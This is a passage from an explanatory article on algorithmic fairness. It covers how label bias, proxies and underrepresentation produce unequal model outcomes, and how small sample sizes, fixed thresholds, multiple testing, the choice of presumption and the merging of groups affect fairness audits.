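| German credit, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 0.998 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

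Removing the whole group produced a statistically significant increase in only two of the eight cases (Adult by sex and the X-rays), while relabelling all of the group's positives did so in six. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the fairness literature overemphasizes underrepresentation in training data and that label bias matters more, especially where proxies are strong.

The experiments support this for the datasets tested, but the two kinds of damage have no common scale. In Adult, removing every woman produced the same 21-point gap as relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women. Which problem does more harm in practice also depends on how often each occurs, which the experiments do not measure.

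Removing 80% of a group can also leave many people. In the version of Adult that Chen and colleagues used, about 1,700 women would remain for training, which may be enough for a simple model with a modest number of features. This fits the scaling formula, in which the damage grows sharply only when a group's count is very low.

Some of the test sets were also tiny. German credit has 1,000 records, 19% of them for people aged 25 or under. A test set of a tenth of the records would contain about 19 people in this age group, only about 11 of them with good credit. The 7-point gap in the original data had a standard deviation of 13 points across runs, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

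Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when labels are slightly biased, it may be better to leave a disadvantaged group out of training altogether. With 20% of positives relabelled, leaving the group out reduced the average gap in six of the eight cases, but in seven of the eight the change was no larger than the spread between runs. The exception was the Adult dataset split by marital status, where leaving out unmarried people also narrowed the gap with the original labels. A likely reason is that 45% of the married people earned over $50,000, compared with 7% of the unmarried, so a model trained only on married people predicts high incomes more readily.

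### How proxies make label bias worse

A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. Ceccon and colleagues measured proxy strength by training a second model to predict each person's group from the other features. The last column of the table gives the probability that this model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

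Suppose past managers underrated good female applicants. If the applications reveal sex, for example through schools or sports clubs, a hiring model trained on the managers' ratings can learn to score women lower. If they reveal nothing about sex, the model underrates both these women and men with similar records.

When Ceccon and colleagues relabelled every positive, the four cases with proxy strength above 0.9 had the four largest gaps. They then removed the strongest proxies from the Adult dataset one at a time, going from 13 features to five. As proxy strength fell from 0.93 to 0.56, the relabelling widened the gap between men and women by less and less. They varied proxies only in combination with label bias, so the experiment shows little about the effect of strong proxies when the labels are accurate.

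Labels can do harm even when the gap is small. In COMPAS, where proxies were weak, relabelling all the Black defendants who had not reoffended only narrowed the gap from 17 points to 15. But the share of non-reoffenders whom the model correctly identified fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants. Another type of model predicted that everyone would reoffend, which gives a gap of zero.

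### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Label bias also occurs without anyone tampering with the data. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a widely used commercial algorithm that helps US health systems find patients who need extra help with complex conditions. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, reports that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted health care costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients because of unequal access to care.

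In a hypothetical example, each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a white patient and $1,400 on a Black patient. A programme that admits patients with predicted costs of at least $5,600 would take white patients with at least three conditions, but Black patients would need at least four.

The algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would have revealed little wrong. The disparity appeared only when the researchers compared its scores with measures of illness, and more records would not fix it. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

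According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias on a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

Choosing a better label may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method for comparing possible labels (total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions) on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available records, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. However, the comparison requires a dataset that records the alternatives as well as costs.

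### Data Bias Profiles

Ceccon and colleagues propose that a dataset should come with a short numerical summary of such problems, which they call a Data Bias Profile. It has three measures, and anyone who holds the data and its group labels can calculate them:

- **Representation difference** is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's. For Adult by sex it is 68% − 32% = 36 points.
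- **Separation difference** is meant to detect label bias. It compares how well a model tells positive from negative cases in each group.
- **Proxy strength** is the score described above.

The separation difference averages two gaps in how often a model ranks qualified people above unqualified people. Suppose a model ranks a qualified man above an unqualified woman 90% of the time, but a qualified woman above an unqualified man 70% of the time, a gap of 20 percentage points. If it also ranks qualified men above unqualified men 85% of the time, and qualified women above unqualified women 79% of the time, the second gap is 6 points. The separation difference is then 13 points.

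When Ceccon and colleagues added one kind of damage at a time, the matching measure rose and the other two stayed fairly flat on nearly all the datasets. The exception was COMPAS, where the separation difference barely changed when they added label bias. They also used the profiles to predict whether a remedy would work. The Adult dataset, grouped by marital status, had strong proxies and a high separation difference, and dropping the feature most closely tied to marital status greatly reduced the gaps between groups. The same step had almost no effect on the gaps in the employment data, which had weak proxies.

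A high separation difference does not prove that labels are biased, because a model also separates cases less well in a group whose outcomes are harder to predict, which Chen and colleagues would call noise. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. They offer no threshold for a worrying score, so for now a profile is useful mainly for comparing datasets. A low score does not prove that labels are good either, because the measure uses only the recorded outcomes. It could miss the flaw in a label like health care costs, which the algorithm predicted equally well for both groups.

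### What 5,440 models showed

*Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) compares many existing datasets instead of damaging a few. Its FairGround collection has 44 tabular datasets with standard code for loading and cleaning them. The researchers combined the datasets with their protected attributes, some singly and some in pairs, to create 136 scenarios. In each scenario, they trained models with ordinary logistic regression and with seven methods for reducing unfairness, repeating each on five random splits of the data, for a total of 5,440 models. Some of the methods alter the training data, others change how the model learns, and one sets a different decision threshold for each group.

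No method was consistently best, and many changed the results by 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. To find out when a method works, Simson and colleagues trained random forests (models that average many decision trees) to predict how much each method's results would differ from those of the plain logistic regression. The forests used only dataset properties, such as size, missing values, group shares and base rates.

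On average, the most influential property was how well the other features predicted the protected attribute, and it mattered for all seven methods. Differences in base rates were critical for some methods and negligible for others. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model against a second model that tries to guess people's group, depended less than the other methods on proxies for the protected attribute and more on structural details such as the proportion of yes-or-no columns. These findings concern a measure that the researchers call equalized odds difference, although their formula compares only true positive rates.

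The forests predicted how much a method would change a disparity, not the disparity's initial size, so FairGround doesn't settle which properties cause unequal results. None of the properties measured label bias, so FairGround cannot test Ceccon and colleagues' main claim either. Its findings on the importance of proxies match theirs, though the two teams share a researcher, Alessandro Fabris. The 44 datasets also overlap heavily, since ten come from one collection of US census surveys and four are versions of the German credit data.

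### Errors in the features

Errors in the features can also lead to unequal results. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that random measurement error can harm one group more than another even when the error is equally large for both.

Random errors in the input data can bias predictions more for one group than another. Suppose an employer predicts job performance from years of experience, and each year is truly worth one point. Group A averages 10 years, group B averages 4, and A is twice as large, so the overall average is 8. If the experience records contain random errors, the fitted line becomes too flat, with a slope of perhaps 0.8, and predictions move towards the overall average. Group A's average prediction is 9.6 instead of 10, and group B's is 4.8 instead of 4. The error is twice as large for group B because its average is twice as far from the overall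 one. More records of the same quality would not correct the slope.

### Images and text

Most of the evidence above comes from tabular data, but in images the effect of underrepresentation depends heavily on which groups an auditor compares. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned trained models on 11 datasets of equal size, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They did this for chest X-rays, skin photographs, online comments and handwritten digits. In the X-rays, the mix of patients' ages made no difference, and the model was as accurate on older people when it was fine-tuned without their images. In the skin photographs, a model fine-tuned without images from one of the source collections was almost 10% less accurate on them.

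Three common explanations did not reliably predict which groups would benefit from more records: scarcity in the original training data, poor model performance on the group, and imbalance between the group's positive and negative cases.

The best predictor was how differently the model represented the groups internally. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before making its decision. In the digits experiment, a model that sorted digits into odd and even represented red and green digits similarly, and it worked on a colour absent from the further training. It represented digits above and below five quite differently, and its accuracy dropped sharply on whichever set was scarce. Alloula and colleagues measured the difference with total variation distance, which is 0 when two groups' representations have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. They proved that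 if the distance is at most ε for both positive and negative cases, changing the mix of groups can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε more than it alters overall accuracy. With a distance of 0.02, that is 4 percentage points. The proof covers models whose internal representation stays fixed, but the pattern also held when the researchers retrained whole networks.

They then tested two large radiology models. Balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by type of imaging procedure or camera view raised average accuracy across the groups by about 3 points. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do better to collect images from more types of equipment. But the researchers compared broad groups such as white and non-white patients, so a smaller ethnic group could still need more data. They also warned that people could misuse the findings to avoid spending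 money on data from marginalized groups.

A group in a text dataset can have enough records overall but too few of a particular kind. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) studies the automated scoring of answers by students who are still learning English. Only 3.76% of English learners' answers were high-scoring, and these made up less than 1% of all answers. Standard training minimizes average error, so these answers have little influence on the model, which can come to associate the language of English learners with low scores. To detect this shortage, an auditor needs to count English learners' answers at each score level, not just in total.

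Alloula and colleagues tested only yes-or-no classification, and they leave the mix of languages and subjects in large language models' training data to future research.

### When training shares differ from real ones

*Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) describes how underrepresentation can also distort estimates of how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer. Its example is a health risk model trained on data from academic medical centres, where a minority makes up 10% of patients, and then used in a region where that group makes up 30%. If the model had an error rate of 16% for the minority and 8% for everyone else, its average error would be 8.8% on the training mix but 10.4% in the region.

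If a developer then forces the model to perform equally well for both groups, its accuracy in the region may rise. The constraint would only have made up for the minority's low share of the training data, but it would look as though fairness itself had improved accuracy. A fair comparison would first correct the group shares in the baseline model's training data and then measure how much the constraint raises or lowers accuracy. This works when only the shares differ. If minority patients in the region also differ from those at the medical centres, reweighting the old records cannot supply the missing information.

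## How can too few records hide a disparity?

Without enough evaluation records, an auditor cannot tell how a system treats a group. The auditor measures the system on one set of people to estimate how it will treat everyone it judges, and a different set would have given somewhat different rates. Statisticians call this variation sampling error. It is about one percentage point either way for the 6,000 men in the hiring example, but for a group of 30 people it can be larger than the disparity the auditor is looking for.

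### Sampling error

Suppose the hiring screen selects 30% of applicants overall but only 20% of one small group, and the auditor has records for 30 members of that group. On average, the screen will select six of the 30. But in about 13% of such samples, it will select nine or more, and the group will seem to do at least as well as applicants overall. In about 12%, it will select three or fewer, and the gap will look at least twice as large as it is.

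This can happen even if the screen involves no randomness. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) examine car insurers whose software always returns the same price for the same customer profile, and they treat the profiles as the random part. In the hiring case, chance determines which 30 members of the group applied. There is no sampling error if the auditor only wants to know what the screen did to those 30 people, but sampling error matters once the auditor makes a claim about how the screen treats the group in general.

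The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, the typical distance between a rate in a sample and the true rate. For a true rate r and a sample of n people, it is √(r(1 − r)/n). At a true rate of 20%, it is 7.3 percentage points for 30 people, 4.0 for 100 and 2.3 for 300. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Suppose the screen selected 20 of the 100 Black women over 50 and 2,980 of the other 9,900 applicants (30.1%). The interval for the women's selection rate is 12% to 28%. The interval for the gap between their rate and everyone else's is 2.2 to 18.0 points, so the data are compatible with both a small disparity and a large one.

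### The chance of finding a real gap

A significance test turns the interval into a yes-or-no answer. The auditor starts by presuming that there is no gap, which is called the null hypothesis. In a two-sided 5% test, the auditor rejects this hypothesis if chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. In practice, the observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors for the auditor to reject it.

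With 30 people, the observed gap therefore has to exceed 14.3 points. The true gap is 10 points, so the auditor will find it only when the gap in the sample happens to be that large, about 28% of the time. This percentage is the test's statistical power, the chance that it detects a disparity of a given size when one exists. The table assumes that the auditor knows the other applicants' 30% rate exactly, which is nearly true when there are thousands of them.

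| People in the group | Observed gap needed for significance | Chance of detecting a true 10-point gap | Minimum detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 points | 28% | about 20 points |
| 100 | 7.8 points | 70% | about 11 points |
| 300 | 4.5 points | 99% | about 7 points |

The last column gives the smallest true gap that the auditor would detect 80% of the time, a conventional standard for "usually". With 30 people, the screen would have to select only about 10% of the group before the audit would usually notice. (These figures use the normal approximation. An exact count for 30 people gives 26% rather than 28%.)

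Low power also exaggerates the disparities that auditors do find. With 30 people, a result in the group's disfavour is significant only if the screen selected four or fewer of them, which puts the measured gap at 16.7 points or more when the true gap is 10.

### Fixed thresholds

Many auditors compare the observed impact ratio with the four-fifths threshold without running a statistical test. If the other applicants' selection rate is 30%, the threshold is 24%. In a group of 30, the auditor then flags a disparity only when the screen selects seven people or fewer.

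| People in the group | Flagged when there is no gap | Missed when the true rates are 20% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28% | 24% |
| 100 | 8% | 19% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

With 30 people, the threshold detects the real gap 76% of the time, and the significance test detects it 28% of the time. But the threshold also wrongly flags more than a quarter of screens that have no real disparity, compared with about 5% for the test.

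Soon after US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, Irwin Greenberg calculated both kinds of error in *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* (1979). He concluded that the rule would miss much real discrimination and often condemn fair practices. A companion paper, *Another Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, worked out exact probabilities for employers with a fixed number of places to fill. Later simulations in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* also produced many false positives where the groups did not differ. Adding a significance test removed many of them, but it also reduces the power to detect real disparities. An auditor who requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a significant result will miss the 10-point gap in a group of 30 about three times out of four.

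Significance tests have the opposite problem when data are plentiful, because they can flag small gaps. Suppose a large employer has 10,000 male and 10,000 female applicants and selects 30% of the men and 28.5% of the women. The gap is statistically significant, although the impact ratio is 0.95. A small employer with 100 of each selects 30% of the men and 20% of the women. Its impact ratio is 0.67, but the gap is not significant. *Unintended Consequences of EEO Enforcement Policies: Being Big is Worse than Being Bad* uses simulations to show that the size of an employer or its applicant pool can affect the finding more than the amount of discrimination does.

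Raghavan and Kim (2024) call the four-fifths rule a crude measure that is often both over- and under-inclusive, and say that courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive. A threshold is still useful for deciding how large a gap matters, which a test against zero does not address. An auditor needs to know both the size of the gap and how precise the estimate is, and neither the threshold nor the test provides both.

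### How many people does an audit need?

Singh and colleagues give a formula for planning the size of an audit that compares two groups:

n = (z₁₋α⸝₂ + z₁₋β)² × (σ₁²/p₁ + σ₂²/(1 − p₁)) / (τ − U_tol)²

Here n is the total number of people and p₁ is the share in group 1. The σ² terms measure how much the metric varies from person to person in each group. For a selection rate r, σ² is r(1 − r). The term τ is the true gap the auditor wants to detect, and U_tol is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate. The z values set the error rates. For a 5% test with 80% power they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

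For selection rates of 30% and 20%, groups of equal size and no tolerance, n is 7.85 × (0.21/0.5 + 0.16/0.5) / 0.01, or about 580 people, 290 from each group. For rates of 30% and 25%, the auditor needs about 1,250 from each group, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. Allowing a tolerance raises the number for the same reason. To show that a true gap of 10 points exceeds a tolerance of 5 points, the auditor needs about 1,160 people from each group instead of 290.

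Singh and colleagues also derive the split between groups that needs the fewest people in total. Group 1's share should be σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂), so the group whose results vary more gets more of the sample. For selection rates of 30% and 20%, the split is 53% to 47%, which saves only about three people out of 580, so equal groups are fine. Often, though, the auditor already has thousands of records from the larger group. The smaller group then needs only about 126 people for the same power, so the 100 Black women over 50 are slightly too few. More records from the larger group would not reduce the 126, because the remaining uncertainty is all about the smaller group.

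A true positive rate counts only qualified people, so σ² becomes TPR × (1 − TPR) divided by the base rate, and the audit needs more people. If the true positive rates are 70% and 60%, the auditor needs about 353 qualified people from each group to detect the gap. That means about 880 applicants per group if 40% of applicants qualify, or about 3,530 if 10% qualify.

The best way to split the sample between groups also changes when base rates differ. If 40% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 qualify, an audit needs about 4,590 people in total with equal groups, but about 4,060 with the recommended split, which takes 68% of the sample from group 2.

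In the hiring example, if the true positive rate for Black women over 50 were 60%, the same as for all women, it would be 12.5 points below the men's rate. The dataset of 10,000 applications would include only about 40 qualified women in this group, giving the auditor about a 36% chance of detecting the gap.

All these calculations start from guesses about the rates the audit is supposed to measure. Singh and colleagues suggest taking these guesses from the model's training data, an earlier audit or a small pilot study, and describe the result as a rough approximation.

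### When the counts are very small

The standard confidence interval fails for tiny groups and can understate the uncertainty. If the screen selects two of ten people, the formula gives a selection rate between −5% and 45%, although a rate can't be negative. If the screen selects none of two people, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the auditor knew the true rate exactly.

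Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose a method that chooses between two tests. The auditor counts how many people the system selected and rejected in the group, and how many it selected and rejected among everyone else. If the smallest of these four counts is at least 30, the auditor uses the standard Wald test. This test computes the gap between the two selection rates and its standard error, √(r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂), where r is each group's selection rate and n its size, and checks whether the gap's 95% confidence interval contains zero. The cut-off applies to the smallest count, not the group's size, so the auditor would use the other test for the 100 Black women over 50, of whom the screen selected 20.

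That test is Bayesian. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is before the auditor sees the data, and updates it with the counts. Ferrara and colleagues use a flat prior, which treats all possible mixes of the four outcomes as equally likely. A computer then draws many mixes from the updated distribution and calculates the gap between the groups for each. The middle 95% of those gaps is the credible interval, and the auditor reports a disparity if it excludes zero. For two selections out of ten, this approach puts the selection rate between about 6% and 52%, a wide range but one that contains only possible values.

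Ferrara and colleagues compared the two intervals on groups from the Adult census data. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each group's rate of high-income predictions and everyone else's.

| Group | People tested | Standard interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
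| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

For a group of two people, the standard method's interval implies that the gap is known to within about a point. Bootstrapping, a common alternative that resamples the same records thousands of times, gave the same interval for this group because resampling two identical results can only produce the same two results. With hundreds of people, the methods agree.

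The exact cut-off matters little as long as it isn't very low. Across all subgroups in 20 random splits of the Adult dataset into training and test data, Ferrara and colleagues detected 1,159 violations with a cut-off of 1, 1,118 with a cut-off of 5 and 1,097 with a cut-off of 30. The number barely changed for cut-offs of 10 and above.

The choice of prior matters for the smallest groups. For the two girls, priors based on the training data lowered the interval's upper end from +48.8 points to between 0 and +3.7. An auditor who uses the method on such groups should state the prior, because much of the estimate depends on it.

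### The resolution limit

A group can be too small to yield a statistically significant result, whatever the system does to its members. Ferrara and colleagues call this the "resolution limit". If a system rejects 90% of people, a group must have at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the auditor can report a disparity. Rejections are so common that 35 people with the same 90% chance of rejection as everyone else would all be rejected about 2.5% of the time, roughly the most that a two-sided 5% test allows in one direction.

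An auditor needs fewer rejections to show a disparity in a small group when the system rejects fewer people overall. If a system rejects half of all people, it must reject at least nine people in a group of ten for the auditor to show a disparity. If it rejects 30%, six are enough. Selective systems, such as those that fill a few jobs from many applicants, are therefore the hardest to audit for small groups. A system that selects one applicant in ten could reject all 30 deaf applicants, and the result would still not be statistically significant.

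### The size-adaptive test against a fixed threshold

Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed rule that reports unfairness whenever the gap in selection rates exceeds 10 percentage points. For both COMPAS and Adult, they trained a model on each of 20 random splits of the data and audited groups defined by race, age, sex and their combinations.

In COMPAS, the fixed rule and the size-adaptive test agreed on some groups and disagreed on others. For one small group, the fixed rule found a violation in every split of the data, but the intervals were too wide to rule out a gap of zero. For another, the fixed rule found a violation in about half of the splits, depending only on which people were in the test set, while the size-adaptive test consistently found none. For a larger group, the fixed rule's result again varied between splits, while the size-adaptive test consistently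 found a violation.

The opposite disagreement also occurred in Adult, where the size-adaptive test flagged a large group's gap of less than 10 points that the fixed rule ignored. This can happen with a group like the 1,522 Black people in the table, whose interval runs from 9.7 to 13.0 points. Their gap is clearly above zero but could be on either side of the fixed rule's 10-point threshold.

These comparisons show that a fixed threshold gives unstable results for small groups. They do not show which approach was right in each case, since nobody knows the true gaps in either dataset, and the researchers present selected groups without an overall rate of agreement. The test is steady partly because it has low power. If it almost never detects a gap in a group of 15, it will give the same answer in almost every division of the data. Because it tests whether the gap is exactly zero, it will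 also flag trivial gaps in very large groups.

When Ferrara and colleagues extended the method to equal opportunity, the intervals were wider for the same groups, because only qualified people count.

### Many subgroups, many tests

Each attribute an auditor adds multiplies the number of subgroups. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit that might be needed in Europe. It covers three attributes with two values each, gender with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 groups, even without age. The 10,000 applications in the hiring example would provide fewer than four people per group on average, and many groups would be empty.

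A second problem is that an auditor who makes many comparisons should expect false alarms, even if every group is large enough. A test at the 5% significance level wrongly flags about one fair comparison in twenty. Suppose the auditor divides the applicants by sex, five racial groups, four age bands and disability, which makes 80 groups, and the screen treats all of them alike. The auditor should expect about four false flags, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 98%. With 2,592 groups, the expected number of false flags is about 130.

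Small groups can also distort the impact ratio, because it compares each group with the most selected one. Take ten groups of 30 people, each with a true selection rate of 30%. By chance, the highest observed rate will average about 43% and the lowest about 17%, an impact ratio of about 0.4. The groups would need about 450 people each for the lowest rate to reach four-fifths of the highest on average. Greenberg's 1979 paper included similar calculations for up to ten groups.

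The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For 80 groups, the threshold for each test falls to 0.0625%, and the observed gap must exceed 3.42 standard errors instead of 1.96. This makes false alarms rare but also makes real gaps harder to detect. The chance of detecting the 10-point gap falls from 70% to 18% in a group of 100, and from 28% to about 2% in a group of 30. Auditors can use less strict methods that limit the expected share of false flags among all flags, such as the one in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023).

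Repeating an audit adds to the number of tests. An employer that audits the same 80 groups every quarter runs 320 tests a year and should expect 16 false flags if the screen is fair. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, points out that reusing the same data for several audits also undermines the usual statistical guarantees. Correcting for the number of audits is even harder when nobody knows in advance how many there will be.

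An auditor can limit the problem by naming the groups and metrics before looking at the data. But a short list chosen in advance can leave out the group that the system treats worst, and a wide search for that group will also find groups that look badly treated by chance. One solution is to use the wide search only to pick candidate groups and then test those few on new records.

### What "no significant disparity" can mean

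Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested *KAISEN*, an audit tool for medical risk models, on synthetic patients. They list three explanations for an audit that finds no disparity. There may be none, the auditor may have looked at the wrong features, or the group may have been too small for the test to detect anything. The printed output looks the same in all three cases.

Suppose the hiring screen selects eight of 30 people in a group, or 27%, against 30% for everyone else. The auditor could truthfully report "no statistically significant disparity", even though the 95% interval for the group's selection rate runs from about 11% to 42%. With so few records, the screen could be selecting the group far less often than others, or more often.

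If the group had 3,000 people and the selection rates were the same, the interval for the group's rate would be 25.1% to 28.2%, and the gap would be significant. If the screen selected 29.5% of the 3,000 instead, the gap would not be significant, and the auditor could also say that it is unlikely to be much more than two points. A finding of no significant disparity is informative only alongside the interval or the smallest gap that the audit could usually have detected.

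*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that in significance testing, data can provide significant evidence against a null hypothesis but can't significantly confirm it. The paper therefore criticizes New York City's rules on audits of hiring software, which it says call for statistically significant results without specifying which hypothesis the auditor is testing. If the hypothesis is that the tool is fair, and it is, no amount of data will produce a significant result.

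### Who has to prove what

Like a legal presumption, the null hypothesis determines who gets the benefit of the doubt when data are scarce. Himmelreich and colleagues call the presumption of fairness the optimist's approach and the presumption of unfairness the pessimist's. They judge a model by the highest level of performance that it could be meeting for every group. The optimist estimates each group's performance by the upper end of its confidence interval, and the pessimist by the lower end. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on 25 people from one group. The optimist would credit it with 93% accuracy and the pessimist with 67%. With 1,000 people, the figures would be 82% and 78%.

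The optimist's score for the group therefore falls as data accumulate, unless the model is better than it looked. This gives a company a reason to "look the other way", as Himmelreich and colleagues put it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* finds the same incentive in the New York rules, which do not fix the period that the data must cover. Under a presumption of fairness, an employer therefore gains by releasing as little data as possible.

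Himmelreich and colleagues tested whether the incentive appears in practice. They trained models on growing portions of 18 standard datasets and found that the optimist's score tended to rise with more data. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the added records were training data, which made the models more accurate. Adding only evaluation records doesn't improve the model, so a company that did this would still tend to see its optimist's score fall.

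Huang and Hooker argue for the pessimist's presumption in regulatory audits, because the company controls the system. They borrow equivalence testing from drug regulation, where a manufacturer must show that a generic medicine works similarly enough to the original. The auditor first sets a tolerance, then calculates a 90% interval for the gap. The system passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "Insufficient Information", which does not count as a pass.

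Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, also use a tolerance but keep the presumption in the company's favor for formal findings. They want an auditor to certify a violation only if the lower end of the interval exceeds the tolerance, because a false accusation can do serious harm. For early warning, where missing a real problem may be worse, they offer a more sensitive test that produces more false alarms near the tolerance. On this view, the right presumption depends on how the audit's result will be used.

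The choice of presumption can change the verdict on the same data. The table shows the verdicts under three presumptions, with a tolerance of 5 points, for the 100 Black women over 50, whose selection rate was 10.1 points below everyone else's.

| Presumption | What the auditor checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| There is no gap | Does the 95% interval (2.2 to 18.0 points) exclude zero? | Yes, so the disparity is significant |
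| The gap is 5 points or less | Is the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval (3.5 points) above 5? | No, so the auditor cannot certify a violation |
| The gap is 5 points or more | Does the 90% interval (3.5 to 16.7 points) lie within 5 points of zero? | No, so the screen does not pass |

Under Huang and Hooker's rule, the verdict is insufficient information, since the interval lies partly inside the tolerance and partly outside.

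The presumption makes no difference where gaps are large and data are plentiful. Huang and Hooker applied their method to quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, with prices for up to 923 postcode areas each. All 34 failed, charging $34 to $158 a year more in areas where most residents belong to minorities than in white areas of comparable risk. An ordinary significance test also flagged all 34.

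Under the pessimist's presumption, a fair system may be unable to pass when the group is small. With 100 people in the group and a 5-point tolerance, the 90% interval extends about 7.5 points on either side of the estimate, so it cannot fit within the tolerance even if the screen selects the group at exactly the same rate as everyone else. For a fair screen to have an 80% chance of passing, the auditor would need about 720 people from the group.

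With a wider tolerance, an audit can reach a verdict with fewer people, but a pass is then evidence only against larger disparities. With a 15-point tolerance and 100 people, a fair screen would pass about 90% of the time, but a screen that selected the group at 20% instead of 30% would also pass about a third of the time. The auditor therefore has to set the tolerance by judging how much disparity is acceptable, before anyone sees how many records there are. Huang and Hooker's protocol requires the auditor to fix it in advance.

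When the verdict is insufficient information, they want the auditor to collect more data or follow an escalation procedure agreed beforehand. For some groups, enough data will not arrive in time. An employer that receives 100 applications a year from Black women over 50 would need about seven years to collect 720, and by then it would probably have replaced the hiring screen.

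## What happens when small groups are merged, dropped or weighted by size?

An auditor who cannot get more records on a small group may merge it with other groups, drop it or use a measure that weights each group by its size. These steps make the results steadier, but they can also hide a real disparity, even one that the records were sufficient to show.

### Merging and dropping

Suppose the hiring screen selects 5 of the 50 applicants from one small ethnic group (10%), 25 of the 50 from another (50%), and 30% of all other applicants. If the auditor merges the two small groups into a category called "Other", the selection rate for that category is 30 out of 100, or 30%, the same as for everyone else.

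Even with sampling uncertainty, an auditor who kept the two groups separate could have shown that the screen treats each differently from other applicants. The 95% interval is 3% to 22% for the first group and 36% to 64% for the second.

A merged category's rate also depends on its mix of groups. If next year's "Other" applicants are 80 people from the first group and 20 from the second, the category's rate falls to 18%, although the screen treats each group as before. The auditor might then report that "Other" applicants do badly, even though the screen still favours the second group.

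Merging or dropping groups can also raise the impact ratio. With the two groups separate, the lowest ratio is 10% / 50% = 0.2. After the merger it is 1. A merged group's rate always lies between the rates of its parts, so merging can never lower the lowest ratio. Dropping a group can't lower it either. An employer whose tool fails the four-fifths test could therefore pass it by reporting fewer groups. Some rules allow small groups to be left out. New York City's, for example, let auditors of hiring software exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

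### Equal by sex and equal by race

An auditor who reports results by sex and by race, but not by both together, is also merging groups. Black women's results go into the rate for women and the rate for Black people, and other people's results can cancel them out in both:

| Selected | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| White | 220 of 800 (27.5%) | 260 of 800 (32.5%) | 480 of 1,600 (30%) |
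| Total | 270 of 900 (30%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 540 of 1,800 (30%) |

The screen selects 30% of applicants in each race and each gender, but only 10% of Black women. Black men's high rate brings the rate for Black applicants up to 30%. White applicants are so numerous that their rates need to differ from 30% by only 2.5 points to bring the rates for men and women to 30%.

A system can treat broad groups equally but their subgroups unequally, which Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) call fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their example, a population divides evenly by race and sex, and a system selects exactly the Black men and the white women. Each race and each sex has a 50% selection rate, but the system rejects every Black woman and every white man. They report that standard machine-learning methods produced similar violations on real data. *Intersectional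 Divergence* (2025) reports that in the COMPAS data, the overall error was higher for the racial group that the study treats as privileged, but among men it was higher for the other group.

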